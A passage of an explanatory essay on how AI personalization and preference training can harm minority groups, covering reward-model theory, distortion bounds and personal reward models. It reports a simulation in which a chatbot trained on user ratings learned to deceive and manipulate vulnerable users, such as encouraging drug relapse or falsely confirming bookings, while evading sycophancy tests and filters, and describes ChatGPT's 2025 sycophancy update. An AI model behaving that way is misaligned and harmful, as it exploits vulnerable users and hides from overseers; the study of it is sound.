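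Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, whichever version they used. They also found it more competent and useful, became more willing to follow its advice and told it more about themselves. Personalization cannot explain the changes that were the same in all three groups. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated use. That is likely, but the trial cannot show how much was due to use alone, because it had no group without a chatbot and the topic changed every day.

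Only one of the planned comparisons between versions showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Participants in the questionnaire group ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those without personalization.

Exploratory analyses also suggested that participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations shared more personal information, averaging 3.3 pieces per conversation compared with 3.0 without personalization, and that this number grew faster over the five days. In a final task, they also appeared more willing to accept plausible suggestions from the AI, but no more willing to accept impossible ones.

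On the first day, participants in both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the chatbot intrusive because it already seemed to know them. But the version with memory had nothing to remember yet, and the researchers acknowledge that the different instructions given to the personalized versions may explain the result instead.

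Participants clearly noticed the personalization, so the lack of larger effects was not because it was too subtle. The main analysis compares whole groups and does not show whether personalization affected some kinds of people differently. The data could support at least a rough check for such differences, because the researchers recorded participants' age, personality and circumstances, and a quarter of participants reported a long-term health condition or disability.

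Akbulut and colleagues also discuss a 2025 trial by Hannah Kirk and colleagues, in which some chatbots could draw on earlier conversations. This ability had no average effect on users' social and emotional health, but it made users more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. A lonely person might benefit from such a friend or come to depend on it.

### What trials of this size can detect

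The Kenyan trial was barely large enough to detect its main finding. The estimated gap between weaker and stronger businesses has a standard error of about 0.107. A trial of this size would detect a true gap of 0.27 standard deviations about 70 percent of the time, and a gap half as large only about a quarter of the time. The lack of a clear difference by gender or earlier use of ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that these characteristics do not matter.

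Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations between versions, and ended up with about 330 people in each group. Suppose personalization made one user in ten feel half a standard deviation closer to the chatbot and did not affect anyone else. The average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, far too little to detect. Even if the researchers knew which users were susceptible, they would have only about 33 of them in each group and would detect the effect about half the time.

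Some of the people most likely to be harmed may also be missing from the results. The DeepMind analysis excluded 108 people who started the trial but did not complete all five sessions. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but some may have left because the conversations upset them. In a pilot, the chatbot had sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed its instructions before the main trial. The results therefore don't show what a chatbot without this safeguard would do.

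Alibaba's trial was much larger and could detect a change of less than one percentage point in the share of customers who came back. But customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, and four weeks is too short to show whether agents lose skills they no longer practise. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may likewise take longer than five days to develop, and a business may take longer than two months to recover from bad advice or fail because of it.

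Rare harms are even harder to find. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 330 users would have a 72 percent chance of including none of them. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 100,000 people harmed. Records of everyday chatbot use cover enough people to reveal such cases, but without random assignment it is much harder to tell whether the chatbot caused them.

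## Reward models trained on pooled preferences

Developers trained GPT-4, the model behind the Kenyan business adviser, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps: people judge a model's responses, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and developers adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, the reward model still gives each response a single score. That score can favour a response that badly hurts a minority, even if it also makes users worse off on average.

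### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Each person usually sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of picking X over Y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance. Developers find the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely by minimizing the sum of −ln P over those choices, where P is the predicted probability of each choice. If there are only two responses, X and Y, and a share p of people pick X, then r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

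Suppose X is blunt dieting advice and Y is more cautious. Nine in ten users are slightly better off with X, by 1 point, but the other tenth have an eating disorder and are 20 points worse off. If all users pick the response that is better for them, then

fitted reward difference = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of X

mean effect of X on welfare = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

The fitted reward would be the same if the minority lost 0.1 points or 2,000, because each choice counts as one vote.

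In practice, people choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices contain some information about how much they care. If every user followed the Bradley–Terry model, only 73 percent of the majority would pick X, while practically everyone in the minority would pick Y. The pooled share for X would fall to 66 percent and the reward difference to 0.65. That is closer to the truth, but it still has the wrong sign, because a person who loses 20 points cannot pick Y more than 100 percent of the time.

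Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(k·r) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where k sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. If the model originally gave X half the time and k is 1, it will now give X 90 percent of the time, and mean welfare will fall by 0.44 points. If k is 2, it will give X almost 99 percent of the time, and mean welfare will fall by 0.54 points.

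Unlike in the prasugrel trial, the average result also gets worse, and only the reward improves. The example combines two of the causes of subgroup harm, because the data don't show who belongs to the vulnerable group and they measure choices rather than welfare. If the developers knew which users had an eating disorder, they could give those users Y and everyone else X, and mean welfare would be 0.9 points higher than if everyone got Y.

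Some developers discard even more information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that many prominent projects reduce several people's choices to a majority vote before fitting the reward. A nine-to-one split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous choice.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who they are, which instructions they followed or what mood they were in. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are from high-income families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The chatbot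 learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users a little but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks responses by Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking them by their average win rate against the other responses. At the best fit, no small change to a response's reward can improve the predictions, so the response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must follow the Borda order. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can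 give each response any score.

This ranking can go wrong. Suppose it covers three responses, and 60 percent of users want detail while 40 percent want a short answer.

| Response | Value to users who want detail | Value to users who want brevity | Mean value | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Short and clear | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
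| Short and vague | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.20 | −1.2 |

The detailed response has the highest mean value, and a majority prefers it to either of the others. But the reward model ranks the short, clear response first, because everybody prefers it to the vague one. Without the vague response, the detailed one would have ranked first. The ranking therefore depends on which bad responses people saw. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem with near-copies. A language model may phrase one answer in many ways, and adding more versions can change the scores of other answers.

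The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the users who want detail claimed to prefer the vague response to the clear one, the detailed response would win.

In this example, pooling lowers the average but benefits the minority, so it does not always favour the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that divide them, which can protect minorities but can also produce bland answers. The Borda count largely ignores how strongly people feel because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, it replaces a response's value to each person with its rank among all the responses for that person. A disastrous response and a mildly annoying one can both rank last. They point out that this is sometimes an advantage, because a few people with extreme preferences could otherwise dominate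 the result.

Pooling preferences doesn't distort the ranking if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then generally ranks responses by their mean value. Problems arise when some responses, such as information about Pell Grants, divide people more than other responses do.

Real reward models have a further weakness because they score every response with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with a linear scoring rule can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The cause is similar to that of the sleep-apnoea model's errors, in that the parameters that best fit most comparisons can be wrong for a particular one. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

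### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and fits them to people's choices with

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical model, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution for a response suggests that its value depends on something the data do not record. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

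r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

A low r² means that hidden context explains much of the variation.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The first version had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. When they pooled the two halves without labelling them, r² fell to 0.53, which indicated that information was missing.

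The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
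|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse versions compare responses by the first percentile of their scores instead of the mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their first percentiles are about −2.7 and −1.3, so the safe answer ranks higher.

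The best risk-averse model had roughly half the standard model's rate of harmful preferences, but scored two percentage points lower on helpfulness. The improvement came entirely from risk aversion, since both new models did worse than the standard one when they used mean scores. The experiment tested only the scores and did not include training a chatbot on them. Its hidden context was a pair of instructions rather than differences between kinds of users.

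Estimating a distribution does not recover the information lost in pooling. In the dieting example, 90 percent of users pick X, so the formula gives X the higher mean, by 1.28 times the combined standard deviation, even though its true mean is lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the correct order of mean values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Risk aversion could also harm some users. Students disagree about the value of information on Pell Grants, so a model that penalizes disagreement might avoid the subject even though some students badly need the information.

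### Preferences as the outcome of an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the language of clinical trials to this problem. The treatment is a prompt together with two responses, and the outcome is which response the person prefers. Each person has a potential choice for every possible pair of responses, but developers observe only a few. A reward model trained on everyone's choices estimates an average effect, and differences between users are heterogeneous treatment effects. Developers who care about particular groups need to estimate

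E[L(x; y, y′) | C = c]

where L is 1 if a person given prompt x prefers response y to y′, and C is a characteristic of the person, such as their expertise or what they want from the chatbot.

Trials assign treatments at random, but chatbot users often write the prompts whose responses they judge. This causes confounding, because the same user characteristic can affect both the responses a user sees (the treatment) and how the user judges them (the outcome). For example, medical experts tend to ask about specialized topics, get answers full of jargon and like those answers. A reward model may learn that jargon suits these topics, although a newly diagnosed patient asking about them would want plain language.

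Recording who is an expert solves this only if every kind of user has some chance of judging every kind of prompt and response, a condition called overlap. If only experts ask about a rare disease, we cannot infer from their choices what patients would prefer. The imaginary hospital that gave radiotherapy to everyone had the same problem.

In their first experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They invented a user who gives truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three-quarters. They then tested the reward model on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. It predicted this user's choice correctly in 64.5 percent of these pairs when the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, but in only 57.8 percent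 when the correlation was 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell less, from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, so developers who tested only on such pairs would hardly have noticed the problem.

The second experiment added synthetic labels to HH-RLHF, so that each prompt had one choice based on helpfulness and another based on harmlessness. The reward models received each simulated person's objective as input. The researchers varied how often people judged the kind of prompt that matched their objective, then tested the models on mismatched prompts.

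| Matching prompts in training | Basic model | Separate output for each objective | Separate outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% (random) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to predict the person's objective from the reward model's internal summary of the text. The reward model learns to make that prediction difficult, which discourages it from confusing the kind of prompt with what the person wants.

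Without any overlap, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched prompts, although the adversarial model was right 68.4 percent of the time on matching prompts. Changing a tenth of the training prompts gave the adversarial model more than half the improvement that full randomization did. This suggests that developers could gain a lot by asking some people to judge responses to prompts that other kinds of users wrote. But the simulation gave the models each person's exact objective, which developers rarely know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices and showing them pairs of responses that differ in only one respect.

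### How far training can fall short of the best average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the trained policy achieves. In the dieting example, suppose each user gets no value from the response they like less. Then X is worth 0.9 points on average and Y is worth 2, so always choosing X gives a ratio of about 2.2.

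For their general results, they put each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number β for how reliably people pick the response they value more. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. More people would not help.

The proof involves a small group with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5, and a fifth of users get a value of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The special response is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons:

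0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

All the other comparisons are also even, so every response looks equally good and the developers cannot tell which is worth 2.5 times as much as the rest.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on worst-case distortion. Instead of using a reward model, it searches for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard RLHF can do worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β, for large β, when there is no limit on how far the model may drift from its original behaviour, and can grow exponentially with β when there is one.

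Two responses that the original language model often gives may rarely be compared with each other in the training data. The reward model then scores them mainly by how each compares with a third response that the language model almost never gives, and it can rank them in the wrong order.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model produces. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee. This result is encouraging for average outcomes and gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of their own model's responses, but it does not remove the basic limit or protect minorities.

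Nash learning does not protect them either. It would always give X in the dieting example, because most people pick it. In the example with three responses, it would always give the detailed one, which has the highest mean value but is the worst choice for 40 percent of users. Standard RLHF would favour the short, clear response, which suits those users best.

### Guarantees for groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to every group on a list that developers draw up in advance. Their method keeps a separate mix of responses for each group and gives a user who belongs to several groups a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. Each new comparison a user makes updates the mixes for all of that user's groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is free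 to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

A test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. It simulated one comparison per person for training, then used other people's ratings to measure how well each policy served six overlapping groups, including some defined by age, gender and knowledge of coffee.

| Policy | Distortion for the worst-served group |
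|---|---|
| New method with groups | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often | 1.12 |
| New method without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Both policies that ignored groups raised average satisfaction compared with serving each coffee equally often, but they made several groups worse off. This is subgroup harm in real ratings, though only of coffee. For the worst-served group, the new method was only slightly better than serving the coffees equally often. The researchers also used a reserved part of the data to look for groups with unusual tastes, so the benefits may be smaller for other groups.

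The theoretical guarantee requires far more data than this experiment used. For a single prompt with four possible responses and six groups of users, about 1.9 million comparisons would, by the paper's formula, guarantee with 95 percent confidence that no fixed mix beats the policy by more than 10 percentage points (wins minus losses) within a group containing a tenth of users. The formula covers the worst case, and the coffee study needed only about 3,000 comparisons to show a benefit. But the method cannot help a group that developers did not list or cannot identify, such as users with an undisclosed eating disorder.

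### What personal reward models need

If pooling causes the harm, giving each user a separate reward model could prevent it. This would work in the dieting example, provided that users with an eating disorder pick the cautious answer. They would get Y, everyone else would get X, and nobody would be worse off.

The main obstacle to personalizing a reward model is that each person provides very little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, in which 1,287 users have an average of six conversations each. Developers therefore share most of the model between users. According to *PerSPL* (2026), some methods add information about the user to the model's input, and others add a small set of parameters for each user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a common design in which all users share one set of text features and each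 user has personal weights for them. If only a few users care about a feature, such as whether a screen reader can read the answer aloud easily, the shared part of the model may never learn it, and no choice of personal weights can add it.

A little personal data helps. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that its model predicted users' choices correctly 59.8 percent of the time with one earlier comparison per user and 72.7 percent with three, but a fourth did not improve accuracy. On PRISM, its accuracy was between 65 and 68 percent. These averages do not show whether the model works badly for some groups.

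Asking each person more than one question may be more useful than recruiting more people. Suppose half of all users pick X and half pick Y. This could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two equal camps have strong opposing preferences. If developers ask each person the same question twice, indifferent people will often change their answer, while people with strong preferences will not. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of preferences exist and how common they are. Developers could then choose a goal other than the average, such as one that prioritizes the worst-served group.

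Personal reward models do not remove confounding. The models in the second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar were given each person's objective and still failed on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A personal reward model trained on someone's questions about cooking and travel may likewise wrongly predict what that person needs when they first ask about a frightening diagnosis. Such a model also learns only what the person chooses, and users with an eating disorder may well choose the blunt dieting advice that harms them, especially if a chatbot can lead them to rate it highly.

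## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

In the usual form of RLHF, paid annotators rate the responses, and the language model has no information about which annotator will rate each one. Developers can also train a chatbot on ratings from its own users, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings cost nothing, reflect whether customers are satisfied and can help a chatbot adapt to each person. But the chatbot has information about the person who will rate its response. If some users reward bad advice, the chatbot can learn to identify them and give bad advice only to them.

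*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a chatbot learned to single out users who rewarded bad advice, even though they made up only 2 percent of users. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it excessively agreeable after OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training, but there is no evidence that the update singled out vulnerable people.

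### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They used another language model to generate roughly 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling again | Encourage the wish |
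| Booking a flight, hotel or event | Not hearing about an error that they could not see | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk them out of it |
| Advice about trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree, even with extreme views |

A language model also played the users, rating each response from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up from users and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make responses like the well-rated ones more likely and responses like the badly rated ones less likely. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped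 rising.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The model learned it within a few rounds, and its responses became more extreme with further training. This is surprising because the original model behaved well in most of these situations, and the method could only discover harmful responses that the model produced by chance. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

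### Bad advice for 2 percent of users

Almost any user would plausibly reward a false report of a successful booking, because the error is hidden, but it is much less plausible that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to drink or steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users, each with a short profile that the chatbot could read. Vulnerable users, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded bad advice, while users described as independent rewarded good advice.

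Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while behaving well with nearly everyone else. In a version with 10 percent vulnerable users, the researchers tested the trained model with two profiles of the same man, who was exhausted at work and tempted to take methamphetamine again. The model encouraged him to take it when his profile described him as too dependent on the chatbot. When the profile instead described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model warned him about relapse and suggested other ways to cope.

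Suppose most users rate good advice 8 and bad advice 2, while vulnerable users rate good advice 4 and bad advice 9. Training on these ratings favours a chatbot that gives good advice to most users and bad advice to vulnerable ones.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
| Bad advice for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Bad advice for vulnerable users only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

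The average rating is highest when the model gives each group the answers that group rates highest. For the same mathematical reason, a fully flexible policy protects every recorded group when it optimizes the right outcome. Here the outcome is a rating, which differs from welfare for 2 percent of users, so flexibility harms them. A model that could not tell users apart would give everyone good advice. In the earlier dieting example, the harm came from a lack of information about users, because most of them preferred the advice that was dangerous for the minority.

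Targeting the vulnerable users raises the average by only 0.1 points. A developer would see a small improvement in satisfaction and have no reason to suspect a problem.

### How the model recognized vulnerable users

With these invented ratings, bad advice gains 5 points if the user is vulnerable and loses 6 points if not. It raises the expected rating only when the user has more than a 6/11 chance, or about 55 percent, of being vulnerable. If 2 percent of all users are vulnerable, a sign of vulnerability must be about 59 times as common among vulnerable users as among others to raise the chance that far. The profiles in the main experiment easily met this requirement because users' vulnerability was nearly explicit in them.

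Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious signs of vulnerability, in experiments where half of the users were vulnerable. In one, vulnerable users' profiles mentioned red objects and other users' profiles mentioned blue ones. The model learned to give bad advice to people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" in the original profiles may have made the model more careful at first.

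In another experiment, vulnerable users and other users started with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It gave harmful responses in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

Signals this weak would probably not lead to the same targeting if only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Harmful responses were less than four times as common with vulnerable users as with other users. With the invented ratings, giving bad advice to users who show a signal of that strength raises the average rating only if at least 24 percent of users are vulnerable. A real chatbot might get stronger signals from long conversations or from its memory of earlier ones, but the simulation does not measure how strong those signals would be.

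### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a standard test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The first sycophancy test compares a model's answers to quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes. The second checks whether a model praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

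Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original. The therapy model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users showed no difference. The tests did not trigger the harmful behaviour because none of them resembles a conversation with a dependent person asking for permission to gamble. The researchers compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this behaviour arose from ordinary training.

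Testing the model on a random sample of its real conversations would be better, but the sample would have to be large. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 conversations with different users has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. A developer who finds one or two harmful responses may also dismiss them as isolated errors unless someone compares the users who received them with everyone else. Outside testers usually do not even have the conversations used in training.

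Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably reveal the problem either. When the researchers asked the model to reason in writing before answering, the reasoning almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user. Some of it also included plans to manipulate the user, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from safety datasets into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations decreased only a little. The models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer who relied on the tests would have underestimated the problem. The harm probably persisted because the safety examples covered other situations, while vulnerable users continued to reward bad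 advice in therapy conversations.

The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, such as giving the second model a set of written principles or adding the rejected conversations back as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every kind of conversation. When the filter stopped the booking model from falsely claiming success, the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was less able to detect.

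In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to give harmful responses from the borderline examples that remained. Filtering one conversation at a time leaves the incentive for such responses in place, since users still give higher ratings to responses that come closer to what they want.

### From simulated users to real ones

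The experiment isolates the mechanism well because the researchers controlled which users rewarded which responses, but it cannot show how often this happens in practice. The users were simulated, their profiles contained unusually clear labels, and the researchers tested the 2 percent case only in therapy conversations. They concede that some of the other situations are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. A more capable model might recognize vulnerable users better, but it might also have stronger safety training, so the effect could be stronger or weaker.

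No direct replication on newer models appears to have been published. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses the related problem of measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users.

There is better evidence that real people reward flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants placed more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and moral integrity, and clearly preferred an AI that validated them unconditionally. This supports the assumption behind the simulation, although liking flattery is much milder than rewarding encouragement to use drugs.

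Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These few cases cannot show that the training was the cause, because those platforms may also attract more vulnerable users or have weaker safeguards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made ChatGPT flatter users and more likely to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday,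 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training already made some use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the update added another reward signal based on them. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

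A small change in how the signals are weighted can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. With 80 percent of the weight on the main signal and 20 percent on users' ratings, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). With a 70/30 split, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1).

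Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving some users the new one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

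The company released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests were not an independent check, because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. If flattery raises ratings, it improves both the reward and the test result. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the new version was good for them.

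### Changes to training and release checks

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes address the main mistake, which was to let a favourable average outweigh specific doubts. But the volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, so their feedback could miss the same harm.

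In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help users who later regret following a chatbot's advice, but it may not help those who remain satisfied with a false belief or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

OpenAI also planned to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. That would let users who dislike flattery turn it off, but users who depend on constant agreement could ask for more of it. The company reported that ChatGPT's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

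Removing users' ratings from training might not eliminate sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) argues mathematically that it can arise even when nothing directly rewards agreement. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable benefits when the model's answers stay close to what users already believe. In the theory, more checking does not solve this, because giving all answers the same scrutiny creates an incentive to exaggerate instead.

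The evidence on what causes sycophancy is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to a common measure, how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. Suppose two models are 55 and 95 percent confident in their answers, and an objection lowers the log odds of each answer by 1. The first model's confidence falls to 31 percent and it changes its answer, while the second's falls to 87 percent and it does not. The first model looks more sycophantic, although the objection influenced both equally. Training after the initial stage mostly changes how confident models are in their answers, so a change in this measure can be misleading.

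### Which users came to harm

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of people harmed by the GPT-4o update or describes who they were. The company acknowledged risks involving mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour, but it did not report results for any group of users. There is also no public evidence that the model learned to target vulnerable people, as the simulated one did. The update may have made ChatGPT more agreeable with everyone, but harmed some users more because agreeing with them was more dangerous.

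*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) provides some evidence, from users' posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy in general, that people react to it differently. One user described serious consequences after ChatGPT convinced them that their project would succeed. But about 10 percent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and one person who identified as a mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming approach. People who post about a chatbot are not a representative sample of its users, however.

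OpenAI could have learned more from its A/B tests by comparing both ratings and signs of distress, delusion or dependence between users with and without the new version. Comparing vulnerable users' ratings separately would not have been enough, because those users might have liked the new version most.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

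| Possible signs in a week | Share of users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs, so they should not be added. The share of messages with suicidal content includes both explicit and indirect signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones.

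If the same rates applied in April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, around 350,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania were using it in a typical week. This is a rough estimate of how many people in one vulnerable group the GPT-4o update could have reached. It does not show how many received sycophantic answers or got worse as a result.

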